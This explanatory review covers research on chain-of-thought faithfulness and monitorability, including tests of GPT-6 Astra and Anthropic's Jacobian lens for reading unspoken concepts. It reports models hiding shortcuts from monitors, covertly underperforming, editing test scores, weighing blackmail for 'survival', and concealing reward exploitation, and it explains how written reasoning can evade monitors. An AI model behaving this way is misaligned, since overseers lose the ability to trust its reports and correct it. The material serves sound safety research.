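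Many of these cases may not fit a simple choice between computation and rationalisation. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that chains of thought that leave out a hint are often not pure rationalisations, because the hint can influence the reasoning as it develops. A model may leave out the hint because mentioning it doesn't help solve the problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

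Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured dependence one sentence at a time. They took a reasoning model with 14 billion weights and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence S, they let the model continue 100 times from just after S. They also had it continue 100 times from just before S, which made it write a new sentence in that place, and kept the cases where the new sentence had a different meaning. The importance of S is

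importance(S) = D_KL(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with S)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they differ more. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time with S and 20% of the time with a different sentence. If we treat all wrong answers as the same answer, the importance is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.83.

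One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model noted that a base-16 digit takes four binary digits and headed for an answer of 5 × 4 = 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero, so the right answer is 19. In sentence 13 the model turned to converting the number to decimal, and its chance of finishing with the right answer rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. Cutting the reasoning short after this sentence, as in Lanham and colleagues' method, would not have revealed the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion and couldn't have given the right answer.

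Across the problems, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that carried out calculations. Once the model has written that it will convert to decimal, the arithmetic mostly follows. The researchers also measured each sentence's effect by blocking attention to it. The results agreed only modestly with those from rewriting, with an average correlation of 0.20.

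This is good evidence that the text can be part of the computation, although it comes from just 20 chains of thought on problems whose outcome was uncertain. It doesn't test whether models disclose the hints they use. If a hint had prompted the model to write sentence 13, this method would have identified the sentence but not the hint.

### Explaining an answer and detecting a clue

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) objects to treating chains of thought as explanations of how a model works. It estimates that, of 1,000 papers from the previous year that used chain of thought, 244 also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did. The hint experiments support the paper's objection. If reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer, a doctor can't assume that a model's reasoning lists everything behind a diagnosis.

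METR replied in August 2025 that reasoning can be very informative even when it isn't a complete account. If a model needs to write down intermediate steps to do a task, those steps have to appear in the text in some form. But Chen and colleagues' hints were so simple that a model could use the answer without writing anything about it.

To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of mock Latin, which has 54. The researchers measured how often each model could solve a clue without written reasoning. They then attached the clues to math problems with whole-number answers. The model had failed each problem in all of ten attempts, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. The models tended to ignore the clues, so METR also wrote a prompt that urged them to use the clues.

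METR scored the reasoning by two standards. The strict standard required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed standard also accepted reasoning that showed the main steps of working the clue out. Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, and a model writes that it saw itself multiplying 8 by 2 in a dream, then adds 7 and answers 23. Its reasoning fails the strict standard but passes the relaxed one.

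Models often failed the strict standard, even on difficult clues. But in 21,272 runs with clues that they couldn't solve without written reasoning, METR found only three plausible failures of the relaxed standard. The text nearly always contained the necessary calculation, which is strong evidence that the models depended on their written reasoning. The result is weaker evidence that they disclosed their use of the clues, because a reader who believed the story about the dream would be wrong about where the answer came from.

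METR then gave a separate model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it whether a clue had been used. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used one and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even when the clue was trivial, it detected about 99% of the runs that used it, apparently because the reasoning didn't look like a real solution.

That would still be too many false alarms for some purposes. If 10 runs in 10,000 used a clue, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 380 others. The test may also have been easier than real monitoring, because the runs without clues involved easier problems and the detector could have responded to that difference in difficulty. The models also used clues because a prompt told them to, and a developer would not expect misconduct to arise that way.

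*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot's replication on 11 models, supports METR's main point. Models often followed simple hints unfaithfully, but when a hint required computation, they followed it at close to the baseline rate. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the answer was A and then rationalised D openly in its reasoning, writing, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D."

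METR and Barez et al. disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. METR expects written reasoning to reveal complicated behaviour, such as planning sabotage over many steps, but accepts that it may not reveal simple behaviour. For example, a model that screens job applications could mark someone down for their race or sex without mentioning either, and all the reasons it gives could be plausible.

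## Written reasoning that reveals less in 2026 models

METR's reassuring 2025 results relied on clues that models couldn't work out without writing something down. Since then, models have learned to solve much harder problems without written reasoning and have become better at controlling what they write. Both changes make a chain of thought less useful for checking on a model.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other organisations, had warned that this could happen. It recommended monitoring models' written reasoning alongside other safety methods, while accepting that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. It also asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect the ability to monitor this reasoning, which might be fragile. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points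 out that one of the paper's authors was Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which released the model at the centre of this section.

### A score for monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They defined monitorability as how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. The observer, or monitor, is usually another language model.

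Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4 while writing out a long multiplication. The text isn't a complete account of the calculation, but a monitor that knows what 2 × 2 is can still follow it. Monitoring fails when the relevant information is missing from the text or when the monitor can't understand it.

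There are three types of test. In intervention tests, researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the change influenced the answer. Process tests use tasks with only a few possible solutions and ask which steps the model took. Outcome tests ask about a property of the result that researchers can check separately, such as whether a program cheats to pass its tests. The score is called g-mean²:

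g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor detects, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything clears none of the other cases, so it scores 0. Flagging half of the cases at random gives 0.25.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only a model's actions, and that longer chains of thought were usually more monitorable. Reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI then used did not materially reduce monitorability.

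Guan and colleagues later traced one apparent counterexample to chance. In that test, the score for detecting deliberate underperformance fell late in a training run. The researchers had run each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and kept every question where the intervention appeared to have an effect. About half of the interventions that do nothing will pass that check by luck, leaving the monitor no influence to detect on those questions.

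Guan and colleagues' new method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether a question counts and the other 40% to calculate the score. The first step therefore has 18 runs of each kind, and a question counts only if the effect is at least 1.96 times its standard error. If the behaviour appears in 4 of 18 runs without the intervention and 10 of 18 with it, the difference is 0.33 and the threshold is 0.30, so the question counts. It would not count if the behaviour appeared in only 9 of 18 runs with the intervention. When they applied this rule to the training run, too few questions qualified after about step 600 for the score to be meaningful.

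### GPT-6 Astra compared with its predecessor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the detailed results. The results below come from tests in which nobody asked or encouraged the model to avoid detection. Sol acted as the monitor for both models.

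| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row arose because Astra's chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's at the same effort setting, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length, the gap largely closed in three sets of tests but remained in two, one on destructive actions and one on health questions where the intervention was a patient's opinion. In those two sets, the intervention changed how often Astra gave certain answers, but its reasoning justified each answer on grounds that seemed unrelated to the intervention. Older models showed the same pattern in the hint experiments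 of 2025.

Astra's wording also made its reasoning harder to monitor. In one set of coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as an ordinary way of dividing code into modules, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

Only part of Astra's better score on actions reflects a real improvement. On the health questions, its final answers did cite the patient's opinion more often than Sol's. In another test, both models were told to leak confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding them. Some other differences came from errors by the monitor or disagreements between the monitor and the grader.

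OpenAI released the model anyway because its other tests showed that Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol did. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that some of this evidence comes from reading Astra's chain of thought, so that evidence is weaker if the chain of thought reveals less. The objection doesn't apply to tests that measure only Astra's actions.

### Answers without written reasoning

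No-CoT capability is a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures it with math competition problems that the model has to answer immediately. AISI finds the difficulty at which the model gets half of the problems right, and expresses it as the time a strong student would need. The result was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra.

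AISI warned that the figure for Astra might be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI's December 2026 estimate for Astra was even higher, at about 40 minutes, compared with no more than about 6 minutes for every model it had tested earlier, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning.

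METR's harder clues required models to write down their steps. A model that no longer needs to do this can leave the steps out, and a monitor then has only the model's actions to judge by. Those may be enough to detect many severe kinds of harm, since the actions would look suspicious. They are less useful for working out why a model did badly at something, because an honest failure and a deliberate one can look identical.

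AISI's December results cover more than Astra. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) had predicted a decline based on 25 expert interviews, a review of published work and internal analysis. By December, AISI had measurements from models it tested before release. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

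### Control over the text

A chain of thought (CoT) is also less trustworthy if the model can write whatever is convenient in it. Researchers test this by giving a model an ordinary problem and an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words, use only lower case or add a given word to every sentence. The model's CoT controllability is the share of these instructions it follows.

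In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to follow such instructions even when told that they were being monitored. Larger models did better, but models had less control over their reasoning when it was longer and when they had gone through more training after the initial text prediction. Six months later, Astra followed 60.9% of the instructions in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The comparison uses chains of similar length because shorter ones are easier to control. AISI ran its own test before Astra's release and got 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

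In one example from the system card, the models had to identify an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 and Sol discussed the strange instruction and then reasoned about the question anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, and still gave the right answer. Its text describes none of the computation that identified the official.

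Models still have limited control over their written reasoning. According to AISI's December report, recent models have trouble keeping a forbidden topic out of their reasoning over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. When a task was too hard to do without a chain of thought, a monitor with full access could always detect that Astra was working on it. OpenAI concluded that the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little written reasoning.

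*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that conclusion with an analogy. Someone plotting a revolution can use a notebook that the secret police will read if they write down only train times and the price of eggs. Similarly, a model might write out the harmless parts of a task and leave out the incriminating part, which may need little thought. OpenAI's test doesn't rule this out, because its monitor looked for mathematics that had no innocent reason to be there.

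Models' control over their chain of thought isn't entirely new either. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control than any newer model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't yet exist.

### What causes the decline

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looked for the causes of both changes. Better base models and some architecture changes raised no-CoT capability. Both reinforcement learning and training on other models' text could raise control.

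A base model is a language model that has so far only learned to predict text. Researchers measure how well it does this by its perplexity. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing evenly among four options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can later do more without a chain of thought. This makes sense because predicting the next token often takes some calculation, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. But newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once, so a correlation across models can't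 show how much of the gain comes from better prediction.

Architecture matters because a transformer's number of layers limits how many steps it can do in a row before it has to produce a token. A model with 60 layers can do 60 steps. A chain of thought gets around this limit because each token goes back in as input and the model can continue from there. A recurrent-depth, or looped, transformer raises the limit by sending the activations through the same layers more than once. Two passes through 60 layers allow 120 steps, all in activations that a monitor reading the text doesn't see.

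The reasons for increased control are less clear. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) suggests that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the text they train on from the reasoning they want to leave alone. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise Astra's chain of thought directly. Even so, Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with OpenAI's earlier models.

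Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that its early stages can make reasoning more monitorable, though this depends strongly on how varied the training data are. The December 2025 result therefore applied to the training OpenAI had done up to then and couldn't be generalized to all reinforcement learning.

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning when it can, and competition mathematics is very different from the misconduct that monitors look for. Control is also measured indirectly. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* explains that researchers test whether models follow instructions because intentional evasion is hard to measure directly, partly because current models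 seem to have no reason to attempt it. A model that can alternate capital and small letters on request may never alter its reasoning unasked. AISI has no figures on how often models do so in ordinary use, and it made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. The proxies are better evidence of what monitors may face in future models than of how often monitors fail now.

### The dispute over Astra

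Around the time of the release, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He worried mainly that developers would increase the number of loops until models did nearly all their reasoning in activations. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Greenblatt had helped investigate, and said the investigation relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

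Pachocki answered within hours that the number of sequential steps in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some of the critics were relieved. A researcher who posts as xuan had argued from the beginning that a little recurrence is much like adding more layers, which developers have always done. These replies settled most of the argument about how far Astra had departed from ordinary transformers, but they didn't explain why Astra was so much harder to monitor.

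Tomek Korbak of OpenAI attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too big for that. It estimates from past trends that a model as capable as Astra would have a no-CoT time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, but AISI measured 30. The scores also fell most in tests where a model might have something to hide. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI traced most of the fall to shorter reasoning, and tests of misconduct are naturally the ones where missing text matters.

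The November study links no-CoT capability to better text prediction, which fits Korbak's explanation, but also to some changes of architecture. Recurrent depth may therefore account for some of the extra minutes, though OpenAI considers its effect on Astra small. The cause matters to other developers because they can agree to avoid a particular architecture, but if better text prediction is enough to make models less readable, every company that improves its models will have the same problem. For this reason *Astra is hard to monitor* calls OpenAI's explanation the worst case and expresses the hope that it is wrong.

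### A penalty that taught a model to say less

Training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning can also make it reveal less, as Google found by accident. Its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. The run included a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, such as tricking a test instead of solving the problem, but the penalty also depended on the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore reduce the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

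Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the text would have thought the penalty was working.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the beginning, 112 of them silently. If the 26% increase applies to shortcuts themselves, it took 1,260 by the end, of which about 459 were silent and 801 mentioned. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while the number it mentioned would have fallen by only about a tenth. Most of the 61% would then reflect a model that wrote less about its shortcuts or used other words for them. (This is a rough calculation, because the 26% measures signs of shortcuts and not a count.)

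Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that making the penalty depend on the reasoning changed the text, but it is little evidence of how Argon itself behaves.

A developer might instead reward informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that does this without using a monitor, so the model has no monitor to learn to satisfy. The reward is based on the mutual information between the chain of thought C and the output Y, which is the uncertainty about the output minus the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought:

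I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

If a model answers yes or no equally often, there is one bit of uncertainty about its answer. Reasoning that always reveals the coming answer provides the whole bit, and text unrelated to the answer provides none. This training improved the monitorability of three models that researchers had deliberately made less monitorable in different ways. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from unaltered models. But even a rationalisation can provide the whole bit. If a hint makes a model choose B, invented reasons for B predict the answer perfectly without mentioning the hint.

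### Underperformance with no stated decision

OpenAI's report on covert underperformance examines cases where a model does worse than it could without saying so. In most of the sessions, the model's written reasoning did not state a decision to underperform.

One explanation is that the model made the decision in its activations and didn't write it down. Another is that it made no decision, because training had given it a habit of putting little effort into certain tasks. In some sessions it may simply have failed. The Argon run shows that a model can learn to leave out what a monitor is looking for, so the absence of a stated decision doesn't rule out the first explanation. It doesn't favor that explanation either, since all three would produce the same text.

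The model's actions don't help much, because poor work looks the same whatever the reason for it. After tests in which researchers told Astra to underperform, OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably. If a model does better on the same task under other conditions, that shows it had the ability. To find out whether it also represented an intention to do badly, researchers would have to examine its activations.

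## Reading a model's unspoken intermediate steps with the Jacobian lens

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a language model has to work out that the animal is a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic described the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool that finds such words in a model's activations. A tool like this becomes more useful as models write down less of their reasoning.

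### How the lens works

The vector in the residual stream at the last layer is easy to read because the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix W_U, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Vectors from earlier layers are harder to read because later layers change how the model represents information. The J-lens uses an estimate of what those later layers usually do.

Suppose we make a small change to h_ℓ,t, the vector at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and at later ones, which we call t′. If the change is small enough, the relationship is nearly linear:

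change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t) × change in h_ℓ,t

The part in brackets is a Jacobian, a table that gives the effect of each coordinate of the earlier vector on each coordinate of the final one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts resembling the text that models learn from:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t]

This gives one matrix per layer, which researchers compute once for each model. To read an activation, they use the matrix in place of all the later layers:

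lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the vector, as the model does before producing its output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a ranked list of words.

The average is important because a direction can affect a word in one context without having much to do with that word in general. Suppose one direction raises the score for "spider" by 1 in each of the 1,000 prompts, while another raises it by 20 in ten prompts and has no effect in the other 990. The second direction has a much larger effect in those ten prompts, but its average effect is only 0.2, so the lens associates the word mainly with the first. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the paper, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call this averaging the "conceptual heart of the method".

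Including later positions also matters, because a model that has just read "Michael Jordan" is unlikely to write "basketball" next but may well use the word later. Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic asked to review the work, notes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that versions of the lens limited to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens, an older method that leaves out J_ℓ and applies W_U directly to the earlier vector.

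Another older method, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three methods on a prompt about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, numbering layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it gave only meaningless fragments. The tuned lens's top word was "red" from layer 38 onwards, so it skipped the step the researchers wanted to see. Nanda explains that a trained matrix picks up whatever tends to follow from a concept, including conclusions the model hasn't reached yet. The Jacobian measures only what the model would become more likely to write if the concept were slightly stronger.

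### The J-space

The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at every layer. There are more tokens than coordinates, so the same activation can be written as a sum of these directions in many ways. The directions A, B and C from our superposition example have the same problem. They add up to zero, so A and 2A + B + C are the same vector. Someone who read the second version would conclude that all three features were present.

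Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time. A layer's J-space is the set of vectors formed by adding at most k of its token directions, each scaled by a non-negative amount, where k is usually 25 or less. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such vector, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space. They chose a limit of about 25 because adding more directions typically improved the match no more than adding random ones.

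The J-space component never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the paper, points out that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up 10% of the model's dimensions or holds 10% of its information.

The model may hold fewer than 25 ideas at once. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that several tokens often stood for one idea, and later experiments supported this. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the readout at any point, and one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of animals, the readout soon included nearly all 80 animals on the list, even those the model hadn't read yet. The model was apparently representing the category "animal" through the names of its members.

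The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once, while most processing goes on separately. If the J-space plays a similar role, a model should be able to report its contents, add to them on request and use them for different tasks. Routine processing should still work without it.

### Swapping one word for another

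To test these predictions, the researchers exchanged one concept for another inside the model. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant". Its pseudoinverse V† reads how much of each is in the activation h, and σ exchanges the two amounts:

c = V†h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

If h contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap subtracts 2.5 units of "spider" and adds 2.5 of "ant". The part of h at right angles to both directions stays the same.

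After this swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence about the web-spinning animal with 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions with one unspoken step, replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind produced the answer that fit the alternative 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "ant" already contains some of "6", so the swap merely inserts the answer. Nanda found this convincing, although in a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts.

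Gurnee and colleagues also found directions for intermediate concepts by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split each direction into its J-space component, which had roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping only the J-space component changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, while swapping only the much larger remainder did so 28% of the time. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values, the rate fell to 6%. This is some of the strongest evidence in the paper because the original directions did not come from the lens.

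The model could also use the same concept to answer different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each question, the edit should have changed at most one answer, as Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps usually failed when the original concept had been weak in the readout, and they worked especially badly for numbers.

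Other swaps changed what the model planned to write. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the readout contained "fight", and the model completed the couplet with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "the morning light". The edit also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", so the model had been using the planned rhyme to choose that word.

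### Reporting a concept and holding it in mind

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before the answer. After they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". When they swapped only the J-space component of a concept, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder.

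The lens is built from effects on what a model writes, so some connection with its reports is expected. A more informative finding is that the model could report a concept without being pushed to write it everywhere. The researchers added the direction for "lightning" while Sonnet read a question about injected thoughts, a version of the introspection test described earlier. The added direction strongly affected the output only where the model had to name the thought. The researchers also identified the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that most strongly copied J-space content from one token to another. Deleting these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported injected concepts from 54% to 9%, while deleting random heads didn't reduce it.

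In another experiment, the model copied a sentence about a painting while following an unrelated instruction. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, the readout included "orange". When it was told to evaluate 3² − 2, the readout showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". The copied sentence did not mention either task. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept appear in the readout less often than telling the model to think about it, but more often than giving no instruction.

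The lens can also follow longer calculations. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout from Opus 4.5 gave 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. This shows which intermediate results the model had reached, but not how it added 4 and 17. It might have combined a rough estimate with a last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, or used some other method. Nanda describes this as the difference between finding a model's variables and finding its algorithms. The lens gives good evidence about the variables, and swapping them gives some control over the answer, but most of the mechanism remains unknown.

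### What a model can do without its J-space

For some tasks, swapping a concept in the J-space makes no difference. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it read each question:

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
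| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it had a French sentence in it) | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. The model evidently used information about the language from outside the J-space to write Spanish, but it relied on the J-space to name the language or answer questions about it.

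Sonnet could continue a passage and break the lines at about the right column without any numbers appearing in the readout. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

The researchers then suppressed the J-space more generally by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token in a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. Scores on multiple-choice exams and on classifying the sentiment of a text hardly changed. Translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Sonnet did much better on school mathematics when it could write out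 its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because it could store intermediate results in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survived as automatic. One definition they suggest is that an automatic task doesn't need the J-space, but under that definition the label would explain little about why those tasks survived. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

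In one of the further tests that Dehaene and Naccache proposed, the model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name a country other than France. When the researchers removed the direction for "France" from the early part of the J-space layers, the model failed to avoid the word about five times as often, though it could still name France when asked. The direction apparently helped the model avoid the word in these layers, so a concept in the readout isn't always one the model is inclined to write.

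### Readouts in alignment tests

Anthropic has long used a scenario in which a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But before the model wrote anything, the readout contained "leverage" while the model read about the affair and "survival" while it read about the shutdown. The readout also contained "fake" and "fictional".

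When the researchers removed the directions for words of this last kind, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs and still refused on ethical grounds in most of the others. Nanda warns that removing these directions may only have stopped the model from writing words such as "test", which would have changed the rest of its reasoning. But the model had also refused in the runs where it didn't mention a test, so Nanda expects part of the effect to be real.

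Other readouts helped to explain puzzling behaviour. Opus 4.5 ignored some search results that an auditor had fabricated. The readout from those results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it was reading. During another audit, Opus 4.6 edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system that produced them. The readout included "manipulation" as the model wrote the false scores.

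The researchers also tried the lens on a model that colleagues had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, but never showed them in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word. Nanda was impressed but cautioned that training a model for such a narrow purpose may leave traces that are unusually easy to find.

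These examples don't show how often the lens gives a false alarm. Suspicious words may also appear because a model is reading about deception or considering a plan that it will reject. Nanda therefore recommends the lens for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour more than for confirming them. A reader commenting on the review tested the lens on a model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, against 0.690 for a simple method based on the words in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

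### Training a model on what it would say if interrupted

If a model reasons with concepts it could put into words, changing what it would say about a situation might also change what it does in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers collected 10,000 tasks, had Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and stopped it at a random turn. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the answers, they gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company's models should behave, and had it apply the relevant ones to the task. They then fine-tuned the model to give the same answers without the principles in the prompt. They trained it only on these answers, not on its work on the tasks.

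One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and the model had to write a progress report. The other used 100 role-plays in which hidden instructions told the model to mislead a user. In both tests, the model responded without being interrupted or asked to reflect. Another model scored each response from 0 (openly disclosing the deception) to 1 (actively promoting it).

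| Dishonesty score | Invented bugs | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, with ethical words removed from the J-space | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, with the same words removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the readouts for the same prompts. Removing the directions for these words undid most of the improvement on the first test and part of it on the second.

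Nanda thinks the improvement is weak evidence about the J-space, since other theories of how language models work could also have predicted it. For example, training a model to write about honesty might make it more honest in some other way. The removal experiment is better evidence, at least for the invented bugs, where removing the words hardly affected the untrained model. On the second test, removing them also made the untrained model more deceptive, so part of the trained model's change had nothing to do with the training.

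### What the lens misses

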